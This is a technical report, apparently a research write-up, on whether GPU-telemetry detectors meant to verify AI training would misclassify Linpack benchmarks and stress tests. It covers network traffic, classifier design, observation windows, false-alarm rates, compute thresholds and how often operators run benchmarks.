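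The rise in average traffic is the easiest difference to look for. Even a byte counter read only once a minute could show HPL-MxP traffic growing by about a quarter in the first half of the run and doubling by the time one eighth of the run remains, because the counter adds up all the bytes sent between readings. This prediction follows from the shrinking matrix and assumes constant speed, and it would need checking against counters from a real run.

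Training traffic can also change over hours, but normally for other reasons. Some developers increase the amount of data per step as training proceeds. The steps then take longer while the gradients stay the same size, so gradient traffic per second falls. This change tends to come in jumps, when developers switch to a new setting, whereas Linpack's traffic follows a smooth curve.

Volume per step is a more direct test, but it requires faster readings. Ten readings a second would give eight or nine for each of Aurora's first HPL-MxP steps, but only two per step when one eighth of the time remains. The observer also has to find where one step ends and the next begins, which is difficult if the software spreads its broadcasts evenly over time.

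HPL's pivot searches would be a distinctive sign, since training has little reason to run a chain of hundreds of tiny all-reduces in every step. Counters are almost useless for finding them because the searches add so little traffic. Over Aurora's entire HPL run, each process would have sent about 4 gigabytes in pivot searches, compared with some 20 terabytes of panel data received. The observer needs packet headers and has to watch the right column of the process grid at the right time.

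An observer can tell a broadcast from a sum by comparing what a processor receives with what it sends on. A processor in a ring broadcast forwards the same bytes it received, while one in a ring all-reduce adds its own numbers before forwarding the result. This test fails if the cluster encrypts its traffic or if the switches add up the gradients instead of the processors, as some NVIDIA switches can.

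### Where the patterns overlap

The closest resemblance is between Linpack's panel broadcasts and the gathering of sharded weights in AI training. Both deliver a large block of numbers to every member of a group just before a matrix multiplication that uses them. The blocks can also be similar in size. One layer of the 70-billion-weight model takes up 1.75 gigabytes, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 gigabytes for each of the first broadcasts in Aurora's HPL-MxP run.

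Training and Linpack traffic differ more in timing. In the training example with 1,024 accelerators, a new layer would be due about every 17 milliseconds during the forward pass, while Aurora's first Linpack panels come 0.88 seconds apart. But a larger batch lengthens the interval between layers and smaller blocks shorten the interval between panels, so the gap can narrow. The origin of the data distinguishes the two more reliably. In training's all-gather, every member supplies a small share, so all of them start sending at about the same time. In Linpack's broadcast, a single process supplies the whole piece, and the others pass it along a ring.

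Some of the collective operations in plain HPL have the same names as those in training. HPL's row swaps contain an all-gather, and its pivot searches are all-reduces. A log that listed only which collectives a program called could therefore look similar for both workloads. If the log also recorded the size of each call and the group that took part, it would show whether the amounts of data shrink during the run.

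Two-dimensional groups are not unique to Linpack either. Developers who combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism also arrange their accelerators in a grid, and each accelerator communicates mainly along the grid's dimensions. The grid's shape is a better clue. Lu and colleagues recommend making the two sides of a Linpack grid about equal, and their largest Frontier run used 172 by 172. In the training example, the grid is 8 by 4 by 32, and the side of eight matches the number of accelerators in a node. Neither shape is required, since Aurora's HPL grid was twice as wide as it was high and sharded training can put every accelerator in one group.

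When Linpack or AI training runs on a single node, its traffic stays on the node's internal links. A network switch records almost nothing from either workload, so most of this evidence cannot be observed from outside the node.

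## What training detectors make of dense matrix work

A detector can use the differences between Linpack and training only if it records the right quantity for long enough. The detectors published in 2026 classify workloads from five seconds to two minutes of data, using either the standard on-chip counters or the power draw of single accelerators. Linpack is not among the named test workloads for any of them, so we have to predict how they would label a Linpack run from their design and their results on the most similar programs tested.

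### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs lasted less than three minutes on average. Their software computes 166 features from each 30-second window of the nine NVML counters. Most features describe the level and spread of each counter. Others measure how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier, or how strong any regular cycle in it is.

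A random forest classifies each window from its features. It consists of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power exceeds some value, and then votes for a class. An algorithm chooses the tests that best separate the labelled examples. Every tree votes for some class, so the forest classifies any window, even one from a program unlike all its examples.

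The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and labelled 3.06% of the non-training cases as training. On undisguised work, it scored above 99% on each of the nine GPU models when it was trained only on examples from the other eight.

Of the 1,404 runs, 867 are training, 352 are inference and 185 are everything else. The 185 include 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing and 34 of idle GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari give Fourier transforms and n-body simulations as examples of the scientific runs, and mention no dense linear algebra.

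Fourier transforms and direct n-body simulations are both poor stand-ins for Linpack. A Fourier transform of a million numbers does at most about six operations per byte it moves, while an H100 needs about 20 to keep its ordinary 32-bit units busy, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A direct n-body simulation, which computes the force between every pair of bodies, does a lot of arithmetic but uses little memory. A million bodies need some 20 trillion operations per time step but fit in a few tens of megabytes. Linpack, like training a large model, keeps the arithmetic units busy and fills the memory.

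In the version of the detector meant for deployment, the first stage decides whether a workload is machine learning at all. Rahman and Tajdari report that this stage relies heavily on levels, such as peak memory use and power draw. A Linpack run has high values for both, so it may well be classified as machine learning.

The second stage separates training from inference. It ignores the level of the readings and uses only their shapes and rhythms, and its examples are all machine learning workloads. It would have to classify any Linpack run that reached it as either training or inference. It could choose inference, which would be wrong but would raise no alarm. With one reading per second, the middle of a large Linpack run looks nearly flat, and it is hard to say which class a flat line resembles more.

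Rahman and Tajdari also left workloads out of an earlier version's training examples, one at a time, and tested it on each. It averaged 97.6%, which is the closest published result to a test on an unfamiliar program. But most of the omitted workloads were similar to ones still in the training examples, such as another language model, and an average over many workloads can hide a complete failure on one.

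The mix of examples may also affect false alarms. Nearly half of the training runs were deliberately disguised, and a classifier that has learned to treat unusual traces as signs of training may be more likely to mislabel an unfamiliar program.

No test used more than eight GPUs, all in one machine. Rahman and Tajdari report that the classifier learned to recognize the collectives of sharded training. None of the nine counters measures traffic between accelerators, so the classifier must have recognized the collectives by their effect on power, utilization and the other readings. In HPL, broadcasts and row swaps could have similar effects late in a run, when the accelerators have to wait for data. On a large cluster, this communication would take place over a slower network and on a different timescale from anything in the examples.

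Filling the gap would take little work, because the code for the workloads is in a public repository and HPL can finish in about half a minute on a node with four H100s. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project with six RTX 3090 graphics cards, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. That project could also fill the gap, though HPL-MxP would be the more informative benchmark there because these consumer cards are slow at 64-bit arithmetic.

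### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp tested much more matrix multiplication. They recorded the current drawn by one H200 for five seconds at a time while it ran the same task in a loop. The 930 undisguised recordings include 510 of training and 170 of inference, using 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The other 250 have 25 non-AI labels, with ten recordings for each.

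Their classifier is also a two-stage random forest. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal's strength is divided among frequencies, and none depends on the absolute amount of current. In tests on language models that were not in its training data, it correctly classified 97% of the traces as training, inference or non-AI. Labeling every trace "training" would have been correct for 55%.

Apart from the idle GPU, each non-AI label refers to a kernel, a single routine that runs on the chip. Some kernels sort, copy memory or compute Fourier transforms. Four multiply matrices, of which one uses FP16, one BF16 and one 8-bit integers. Judging by its label, the fourth uses tall, narrow matrices, like one of the two blocks in Linpack's trailing update. None of the labels refers to 64-bit multiplication or an LU factorization.

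An accuracy of 97% leaves about 32 errors, and only 40 of the 930 traces come from the four multiplication kernels. The classifier could therefore have reached that score whether it got most of those 40 wrong or none of them. Gargiulo and Kulp do not give errors for individual kernels, but they have released the recordings, so other researchers can retrain the classifier and count its errors on each kernel.

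Such a count would require leaving all ten recordings of a kernel out of the training examples together. If nine recordings of a BF16 multiplication are among the examples, the classifier can easily recognize the tenth, which reveals little about how it would treat an unfamiliar matrix program. Gargiulo and Kulp describe grouping their data by AI model, which similarly prevents the classifier from recognizing a language model it has already seen.

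### Why the optimizer update stands out

The clearest sign of training in these recordings is the dip in current at each optimizer update, when the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory. The current stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes, and its fluctuations shift toward lower frequencies during the dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp wrote a supplementary rule that looks for this dip directly. It compares the quietest 20 milliseconds of a recording with the typical level:

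```
dip depth  =  1 - (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median level)
```

The depth is near zero for an almost level trace. If the main classifier has labelled a trace as inference, the rule changes the label to training when the depth exceeds a threshold, which is between 0.32 and 0.47 depending on the version. An idle or throttled chip can also cause a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be at frequencies below 10,000 cycles a second. The optimizer update meets this condition, whereas an idle chip mostly produces high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 cycles a second.

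A loop that repeats one matrix multiplication has no optimizer update, so it doesn't show this dip. It resembles inference in these tests because Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference as forward passes over whole blocks of text, which are mostly large multiplications. If the classifier mistakes the loop for AI work, it would more naturally label it inference than training, and that label would not trigger a rule that limits only training.

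Linpack is a less clear case. Going by the single-node timings for AMD's version of HPL, Aurora's first steps would each contain about 30 milliseconds without GEMM. Part of that time goes into moving rows in memory, which, like the optimizer update, is limited by memory speed. The update can also be about that short. By the earlier estimate of 28 bytes per weight, updating a model with four billion weights would take 23 milliseconds at the H200's full memory speed.

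Early in a run, an HPL trace could therefore dip briefly in every panel step, while memory limits the work. These dips might be too shallow to pass the threshold, or look-ahead might spread the work out so that no dip forms. Recording a few HPL runs with the same probe would settle this.

### Detectors that know only training, and older job classifiers

A verifier can measure how closely a program resembles known training runs instead of assigning it to one of a few classes. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector that measures how far a new power trace lies from its examples, which all come from training Llama models on a single GPU. Traces from training Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the examples. Traces from inference and from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were farther away, and those from BERT, an older language model,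 were near the boundary.

Under this method, a Linpack run causes a false alarm only if it falls near the examples, which seems less likely than a wrong answer to a forced choice. But the abstract mentions no non-AI program among the tests, so we have no measured distance for Linpack. One drawback of the method is that it classifies ResNet training as something else.

Some AI training looks like ordinary scientific computing, so detectors will find it hard to avoid confusing the two. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the power of eight nodes training a ResNet. Each node's power is nearly flat during the main part of the job, much as in physical simulations. A detector that has to catch every kind of training must therefore treat flat traces as possible training, including the trace of a large Linpack run, which is flat for most of its length. A detector that only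 has to catch language model training can be stricter.

Dense matrix work doesn't always draw flat power. Jain and colleagues recorded the power use of LSMS, a program that calculates the properties of materials from first principles. It runs only its matrix inversion on the accelerator and the rest on the ordinary processor. The accelerator is near idle most of the time, at about 170 watts, with bursts of very high power. Each iteration takes tens of seconds. A program like this alternates regularly between high and low power, as large-scale training can, but it is idle for much more of the time than an efficient training run would be.

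Jain and colleagues grouped 18 workloads by how often their power reached each level from half to twice the chip's rating. Programs from different fields ended up in the same groups. The groups are useful for predicting how a program responds to a lower clock speed, which was the researchers' aim, but for a verifier, a similar distribution of power levels is weak evidence of a similar purpose.

Researchers were classifying supercomputer jobs long before they looked for hidden training, but the two 2020 papers considered here did not include Linpack either. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* distinguishes three programs, one each for particle transport, fluid flow and factoring large numbers. *Catch Me If You Can* identifies twelve programs from their power draw. One of these, LU, is a fluid-dynamics benchmark that solves its equations iteratively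 and, despite its name, never factors a dense matrix.

The classifier's performance in *Catch Me If You Can* varied widely between programs. Recall, the share of a program's traces that the classifier recognized, was 100% for LU and several others. It was only 3% for CG, a benchmark that solves sparse equations, because the classifier often confused CG with two other programs. Precision, the share of a label's uses that were correct, was 89% for LU but only 17% for a sorting benchmark. A good overall score therefore doesn't show how well the classifier recognizes each program in the test, let alone a program outside it.

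### Stress tests that repeat one multiplication

Besides Linpack, operators of AI clusters run other dense matrix programs, such as stress tests that multiply matrices over and over to find chips that overheat or make errors. Two examples are gpu-burn and NVIDIA's dcgmproftester.

Every multiplication in these tests is the same size, so they lack the shrinking workload that would reveal a long Linpack run. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 performing 400 trillion a second finishes in under three milliseconds. A current probe could detect the pattern of such short, repeated multiplications, but readings taken once a second show a constant load.

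Average power does not help distinguish gpu-burn from training. Latif and colleagues measured a difference of less than 1% between the two, which is smaller than the possible error of NVML's power readings. Vercellino and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's documentation, put that error at about 5%. Memory use can also be high, since gpu-burn reserves about 90% of the free memory by default.

Simple monitoring rules label such tests as AI work by design. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a monitor that shows users how well they are using their GPUs. If the tensor cores are active at least 50% of the time and the chip's processor blocks at least 60%, the monitor reports "tensor-heavy compute", which it explains as deep-learning training or large-scale inference. Its reference value for full tensor-core use, about 93%, comes from running dcgmproftester, a stress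 test that the rule would therefore label as AI work. The mislabeling does no harm on a dashboard, but the same rule would be a poor basis for enforcement.

Stress tests differ most from training in their network traffic. In a stress test, each chip works alone and exchanges little or no data with the others, while a training run across many nodes has to combine its gradients in every step. If thousands of chips were fully loaded and the network was nearly idle, a verifier with switch counters could rule out a single large training run within minutes.

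Detectors that look at one chip can't use network traffic as evidence, and training on a single GPU doesn't need a network. Network traffic and steadiness over time complement each other as evidence, because Linpack uses the network but its activity changes over the hours, while a stress test stays steady for hours but produces little network traffic.

Some monitoring proposals would themselves add matrix multiplication to a chip's load. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared et al.) describes a scheme in which a verifier regularly sends a chip two pseudorandom matrices and measures how long the chip takes to return the correct product. If another program is using the tensor cores, the answer arrives late. Training would cause a delay, since more than 90% of a language model's floating-point operations are GEMM, but so would Linpack or a stress test, so the delay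 doesn't identify which program is running. The verifier would also have to remove its own probes from any trace it passed to a classifier.

### The window is shorter than the change

Panel steps shorten by more than 90% over a complete Linpack run, but a short window contains almost none of this change. The following figures apply the shrinking-step formula to Aurora's HPL-MxP run, which took about 3.1 hours, and assume constant speed:

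| Observation window | Change in step length at the start | Change with one eighth of the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 30 seconds | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 minutes | 0.7% | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 23% | the run ends first |

At the start of the run, a 30-second window covers about 34 panel steps of 0.88 seconds each. The last step in the window is less than two milliseconds shorter than the first. Ordinary variation between steps would hide this difference, and one reading a second is too infrequent to show individual steps. The steps shorten by more than a tenth within a 30-second window only in the last three and a half minutes, or 2% of the run.

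Rahman and Tajdari gained little accuracy from somewhat longer windows. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. They conclude that a monitor can raise an alarm within 15 seconds without losing meaningful accuracy. That fits their workloads, most of which either repeat the same cycle or do nothing of interest over longer periods, but it does not apply to Linpack, because the useful change there takes ten minutes or more.

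A detector could use the change without analyzing an hour of readings at once, by estimating the cycle length in each short window and storing only that number. If it can count the cycles in a 30-second window to within a tenth of a cycle, it knows the step length to about 0.3%. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring windows, but the step lengths in two windows an hour apart differ by 23%, about 75 times the error. This requires a sensor fast enough to show the steps and a signal in which they are visible.

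A classifier with single-node Linpack runs among its training examples might recognize such runs very well but could still fail on a supercomputer. On a node with four H100s, HPL takes about half a minute, so a 30-second window contains nearly the whole solve, including the end, where the iterations shorten rapidly. On a supercomputer, a window of that length covers 0.3% of the run and looks the same as the next one. An informative test on a small machine would have to use windows much shorter than the solve, taken from its early part.

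### From wrong windows to wrong runs

The false-positive rate of 3.06% seems to be calculated per window. At that rate, the published precision and recall imply about 0.87 non-training cases for every training case. There were only 0.62 non-training runs for every training run, so the longer non-training recordings probably contributed more windows each. An operator who wants to run Linpack cares about the chance that a whole run causes an alarm, which the per-window rate doesn't measure.

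That chance depends on whether errors occur independently. A run of 3.1 hours contains about 367 separate 30-second windows. If each had an independent 3.06% chance of a wrong verdict, the probability of getting through the run without one would be

```
(1 - 0.0306)^367  =  about 0.00001
```

Nearly every run would produce at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is to flag a run only if more than half of its windows look like training. If errors were independent, this rule would flag almost no harmless runs.

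Independence is a poor assumption here. The windows come from the same program on the same machine, and for most of a large Linpack run they look almost identical. If the classifier gets one wrong, it will probably get most of the others wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, all the windows of a run share one verdict:

| Errors within a run | Alarm at any flagged window | Alarm only if most windows are flagged |
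|---|---|---|
| Independent | nearly every run | practically no run |
| Identical | 3% of runs | 3% of runs |

Voting is useless in the second case. Between the extremes, a standard formula gives the number of independent windows that would be worth as much as n correlated ones, if every pair has correlation r:

```
independent windows  =  n / (1 + (n - 1) x r)
```

The 367 windows are equivalent to about ten independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to two if it is 0.5. In the second case, three hours of observation would reduce random error hardly more than the first minute alone.

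The published totals for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier are not enough to calculate its false-alarm rate per run. They cover 26,496 windows, of which roughly 12,300 were not training and about 375 were false alarms. A run had 19 windows on average. The false alarms could be all the windows of about 20 runs, or one window each from 375 of the 537 non-training runs. The share of non-training runs with at least one false alarm could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 70%. Overlap strengthens the correlation between windows from the same run, because each window started 15 seconds after the previous one and shared half of its readings.

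Even if the per-run false-positive rate were known, it would be an average over the chosen workloads. Whatever the average is, the rate for Linpack could be close to 100% if the classifier reliably mistakes it for training, or close to zero if it reliably recognizes it as something else. Raising the threshold for an alarm doesn't necessarily help, because the forest's estimated probability of training is calibrated on its own examples and could be high for a non-training program that is missing from them. To estimate the rate for Linpack, researchers would have to record many complete Linpack runs, on different machines and with different settings, and count each run once.

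### Counting operations instead

Some proposed rules apply only to training runs above a certain number of operations. A prototype from 2026 estimates that number from GPU power, memory activity and traffic between chips. It takes the energy a job uses above idle, subtracts shares for memory, communication and fixed overhead, and divides the rest by the energy per operation. The constants are calibrated on known training runs. For small transformer models trained on two of NVIDIA's older V100 chips, the estimates were typically within 10 to 15% of the true count, and using power alone worked slightly better than combining all three signals.

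The prototype treats the job as training. It starts counting operations when GPU utilization rises above 5% and stops when utilization falls again, so it would count a Linpack run's operations like those of any other job.

For HPL-MxP, the count could be roughly right, because the benchmark also does most of its work in 16-bit multiplications on the tensor cores. For plain HPL, it would be much too high, because a 64-bit operation uses far more energy. The H100s that Vercellino and colleagues measured each performed about 42 trillion 64-bit operations a second at 695 watts. If the estimator was calibrated on training runs where an H100 at this power performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it will report 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip for an hour of HPL, instead of the actual 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

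Neither count would come near the largest thresholds. Aurora's HPL-MxP run took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. The former US reporting rule, which Rahman and Tajdari cite as an example, applied to training runs above 10²⁶. Aurora would have to repeat the benchmark about 780 times to reach that number, which would take over three months of continuous running. Aurora's HPL run took about 1.6 × 10²² operations, so even a tenfold overestimate would be less than 0.2% of the threshold.

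## How long the runs last and how often they happen

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the former US reporting rule. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission also uses 10²³ operations as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

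All these thresholds apply to the arithmetic used to train a model. Linpack doesn't train a model, so an operator could run it all year without coming under any of these laws. The comparison matters to a verifier who estimates operations from outside without knowing their purpose.

Aurora's HPL-MxP run exceeded the lowest of the three figures but reached only 1/78 of 10²⁵. At the same speed, Aurora would need about 10 days to reach 10²⁵ and 99 days to reach 10²⁶. El Capitan, which has the highest HPL-MxP score, would need about 7 and 69 days respectively.

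### Memory limits the size of a run

An operator can't make a single Linpack run last for weeks, because the matrix has to fit in memory. If each number takes s bytes, then

```
memory      =  s x N^2
operations  =  (2/3) x N^3  =  (2/3) x (memory / s)^1.5
```

For HPL-MxP with 2-byte numbers, the three thresholds would require the following amounts of memory:

| Operations in one run | Memory for the matrix | H100s with 80 GB | MI355X accelerators with 288 GB |
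|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 5.6 petabytes | 71,000 | 20,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 122 petabytes | 1.5 million | 420,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 565 petabytes | 7.1 million | 2 million |

The MI355X is the AMD chip in Lux, a machine for AI and science at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, Lux has over 4,000 of these chips, with 1.1 petabytes of memory in total. That memory limits one HPL-MxP run to about 9 × 10²¹ operations. An operator could exceed this limit somewhat by keeping part of the matrix in the host computers' memory, but this would slow the run down.

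Training has no such limit. A developer can keep feeding new data to a model that occupies the same memory for months.

Memory also explains how long the runs last. Doubling the number of identical nodes doubles the memory, so the machine can hold a problem that takes 2.8 times as many operations. The machine is only twice as fast, so the run takes 1.4 times as long. In general, the time grows with the square root of the number of nodes.

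Aurora's measurements fit this rule. Goto and colleagues ran HPL on a single node at 139 teraflop/s with a matrix of 307,968 rows, which takes about 2.3 minutes. By this rule, a run on 9,234 nodes should take 3.7 hours. The actual run took about 4.4 hours, mainly because each node reached only 78.8% of its single-node speed.

| Machine | HPL run that fills the memory |
|---|---|
| One node with eight H100s | about 45 seconds |
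| One Aurora node | about 2.3 minutes |
| 10,000 H100s | about 27 minutes |
| Lux | 57 minutes at its peak 64-bit speed, longer in practice |
| Aurora, 9,234 nodes | about 4.4 hours |

The two H100 figures are extrapolated from the speed that Vercellino and colleagues measured on four H100s, assuming that speed per chip does not fall as the cluster grows. HPL-MxP runs should be similar in length or, as on Aurora, somewhat shorter.

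### Short runs can also be training

If a cluster runs at full load for a week without a break, a single Linpack run can't be the reason. A few hours at full load are harder to interpret, because many training runs are that short.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens therefore takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, which 1,024 H100s at 400 trillion operations a second each would finish in just under three hours. Aurora's HPL-MxP run used enough operations to train a new model with 7 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens.

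Neither job would come near 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator could ignore all short runs unless it set a lower threshold or also restricted fine-tuning. However, failures interrupt long training runs, so a few hours of full load may be part of a longer run that will resume.

An operator may run Linpack repeatedly for a day or more during a burn-in, a long test meant to make weak parts fail early. The total time then looks more like training, but power should drop between runs, and each new run should begin with its longest panel steps.

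### Results on the public lists

Most of the 500 entries on each TOP500 list repeat a result from an earlier list. The number of new systems gives a better idea of how many machines have recently run the benchmark:

| List | New systems |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 44 or more |
| November 2025 | 45 |
| June 2026 | about 25 or more |
| November 2026 | 27 |

The November 2025 count comes from The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, and the November 2026 count comes from TOP500 (2026). The June figures are inferences. TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) reports that the last system on the June 2025 list had been at position 456 six months before. The 44 systems below it must have dropped off the list, unless their operators submitted better scores, and about as many others must have replaced them. The last system on the June 2026 list had previously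 been at position 475.

This method misses new machines that replaced retired ones higher up the list. It probably undercounts June 2026 considerably, since TOP500 calls the 27 new systems in November the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". A year's two lists, which have 1,000 entries in total, therefore probably contain 60 to 100 new machines.

Far fewer operators publish HPL-MxP scores. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives these ten leading results for June 2026. The last column is calculated from the scores.

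| Machine | HPL-MxP score, exaflop/s | Multiple of the HPL score | Days to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 16.7 | 9.6 | 7 |
| Aurora, United States | 11.6 | 11.5 | 10 |
| Frontier, United States | 11.4 | 8.4 | 10 |
| LineShine, China | 7.92 | 3.6 | 15 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 7.92 | 7.9 | 15 |
| HPC7, Italy | 4.3 | 7.5 | 27 |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 3.3 | 24.4 | 35 |
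| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 2.37 or 1.22 | 16.4 or 8.3 | 49 or 95 |
| LUMI, Finland | 2.35 | 6.2 | 49 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 2.0 | 4.5 | 58 |

TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* lists El Capitan, Aurora, Frontier, JUPITER and CHIE-4 as the top five systems in November 2025. Half a year later, only two of the top seven results were new, those of LineShine and HPC7.

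ABCI 3.0 has two scores, so its operators must have completed at least two runs. The higher score is nearly twice the lower, about the difference we would expect between 8-bit and 16-bit multiplication.

### Aurora and El Capitan

Two of the largest machines show how differently operators behave once they have a good score.

Aurora's team ran the benchmarks in three campaigns within a year. In November 2023, HPL reached 0.585 exaflop/s on 5,439 nodes. In May 2024, it reached 1.012 exaflop/s on 9,234 nodes, and HPL-MxP reached 10.6 exaflop/s. In November 2024, the team raised the HPL-MxP score to 11.64 exaflop/s, while the HPL score did not change. Aurora then began regular scientific work, and as of September 2026 the team had submitted no further results from the full system.

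If the matrix filled the same share of memory each time, the runs that produced these four different scores took about 14 hours altogether, or 0.16% of a year. Operators have a reason not to repeat them unnecessarily. At the power listed for Aurora, one full HPL run uses about 170 megawatt-hours of electricity, and it makes 9,234 nodes unavailable to other users for more than four hours.

El Capitan already led the TOP500 list in June 2025 with 1.742 exaflop/s, but its operators measured it again. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives the new score as 1.809 exaflop/s. The machine had grown by about 3%, from 11.04 to 11.34 million cores, which accounts for most of the improvement of just under 4%. JUPITER's operators also submitted a new measurement for the November list, which raised its score to 1.000 exaflop/s.

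El Capitan's HPL-MxP result stayed the same when its HPL result changed. In June 2026 it was still listed with the old HPL score and core count, so the operators apparently reran only HPL for the list.

Frontier's HPL-MxP score rose from 6.86 exaflop/s in May 2022 to 9.95 a year later, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing facility that operates the machine, and has since reached 11.4. A verifier should therefore expect most full-scale runs in a machine's first year or two, with occasional ones after an upgrade or a software improvement.

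### Runs that no list shows

A list contains at most the best result from each campaign, which operators reach after trying other block sizes, process grids and network settings. Goto and colleagues could not test each setting separately on the full machine because they had it only for limited periods. An operator can stop a tuning run early because the speed of the first panel steps shows whether a setting helps.

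Other attempts fail, and the operator has to start again. Let T be the length of an undisturbed run and M the average time between faults that would stop it. If faults occur at random, the expected time until one run succeeds is

```
expected time  =  M x (e^(T/M) - 1)
```

With T = 4.4 hours and one such fault every 24 hours, completing a run takes 4.8 hours on average, including failed attempts, so failures add little. With a fault every 5 hours, it takes 7 hours and 2.4 attempts on average. New machines tend to have more faults than settled ones, which is another reason to expect more Linpack runs in the first year.

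Some operators run HPL on a new machine without submitting a score. According to The Next Platform, the Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycott the TOP500 list, even if they use the benchmark while bringing a system into service. LineShine, a large Chinese system, has since been submitted, but TOP500 reports no others on the November 2026 list.

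Linpack works well as an acceptance test, in which a buyer checks that a machine performs as the contract promises. It loads all the processors and the network at once, measures a speed that the buyer can compare with the promised one, and checks its own answer. For the same reasons, operators can use it after maintenance to check that the machine is as fast as before. OLCF similarly considers OpenMxP, the HPL-MxP program it used on Frontier, more valuable for showing how well a machine is working than for producing competition scores.

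Linpack can serve as a health check on a single node. All nodes of the same type should reach nearly the same speed, so a node at 125 teraflop/s would stand out on a machine where the others reach 139. Slow nodes are important to find because the other nodes would have to wait for them in a full-system run. Goto and colleagues describe testing for slow nodes and unstable links before large jobs, though the examples they name are network tests.

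Hardware sellers also run the benchmark on small systems. Dell Technologies reports HPL and HPL-MxP results for one, two and four nodes. The four-node HPL score, about 1.5 petaflop/s, is below the 2.857 petaflop/s that the TOP500 required in November 2026, so the list doesn't show tests on systems this small, however often they happen.

### Commercial AI clusters

Dell's figure of about 370 teraflop/s per node implies that an AI cluster would need only eight nodes to get onto the list. Companies own many larger clusters, which must be absent mainly because their owners choose not to submit results.

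Some companies submit Linpack scores. Microsoft submitted one for Eagle, and the telecommunications company SoftBank owns CHIE-4, the largest new system on the November 2025 TOP500 list. Of the 45 new systems on that list, 21 combined Intel processors with NVIDIA H100, H200 or B200 chips, which are common in AI clusters. A detector built for such chips would therefore encounter Linpack runs even if only supercomputing centers used the benchmark.

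But these entries represent a small part of the world's AI hardware. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* quotes an estimate from the list's organizers that five US companies owned 71% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It also reports that the two largest AI sites together have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. About 13,000 H100s, less than 1% of that number, would match Eagle's score at the HPL speed that Vercellino and colleagues measured. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* concludes that the vast majority of new hardware never reaches the ranking.

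An AI company that has published no Linpack score may still run the benchmark privately, since its new clusters need acceptance tests too. But it could instead run a short training job, which tests the chips and the network in a way that is closer to the cluster's purpose, or use stress tests such as gpu-burn, which can find faulty chips. We therefore expect fewer full Linpack runs on a commercial AI cluster than on a supercomputer of the same size, but this is a guess, because AI companies publish little about their testing.

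### Benchmark hours per cluster

Operators rarely publish complete job logs, so any estimate of the yearly total depends on assumptions. The assumptions below are meant to cover most large clusters.

In the low case, a full-system run takes half an hour, as it does on 10,000 H100s. The operator does three runs in the first year (two for acceptance testing and one for a list or an internal record) and none after that.

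In the high case, a run takes four hours, about as long as on Aurora. The first year has 50 runs. It begins with a three-day burn-in of 18 consecutive runs, followed by three campaigns of ten attempts each and then two checks after maintenance. Each later year has 12 runs: two after each of four maintenance periods and four more to improve the score. Every attempt counts as four hours, although many would fail or stop sooner.

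| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Full-system runs in the first year | 3 | 50 |
| Hours in the first year | 1.5 | 200 |
| Full-system runs in a later year | 0 | 12 |
| Hours in a later year | 0 | 48 |
| Average over five years | 0.3 hours a year | 78 hours a year |

Even in the high case, full-system Linpack takes up 2.3% of the first year and 0.5% of each later year. Aurora's published results account for 14 hours, which falls between the two cases. The high case allows for about 13 times as many hours of unpublished attempts.

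Lux allows a rough check on the upper end. Its 500 or more nodes could provide at least 4.4 million node-hours a year, but Tom's Hardware puts the available total at 3.5 million. If the difference is time set aside for other purposes, maintenance, repairs and all tests share about 20% of the year. Benchmarks are unlikely to take all of that, though they could take 2% of the year without cutting into users' time.

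Single-node checks follow a different pattern, so they need their own estimate. Suppose the cluster has 1,250 nodes with eight accelerators each. In the low case, the operator checks each node once a year for one minute. In the high case, the operator checks each node every week, repeating the benchmark for ten minutes each time.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per node per year | 1 | 52 |
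| Checks on the whole cluster per year | 1,250 | 65,000 |
| Time per node per year | 1 minute | 8.7 hours |

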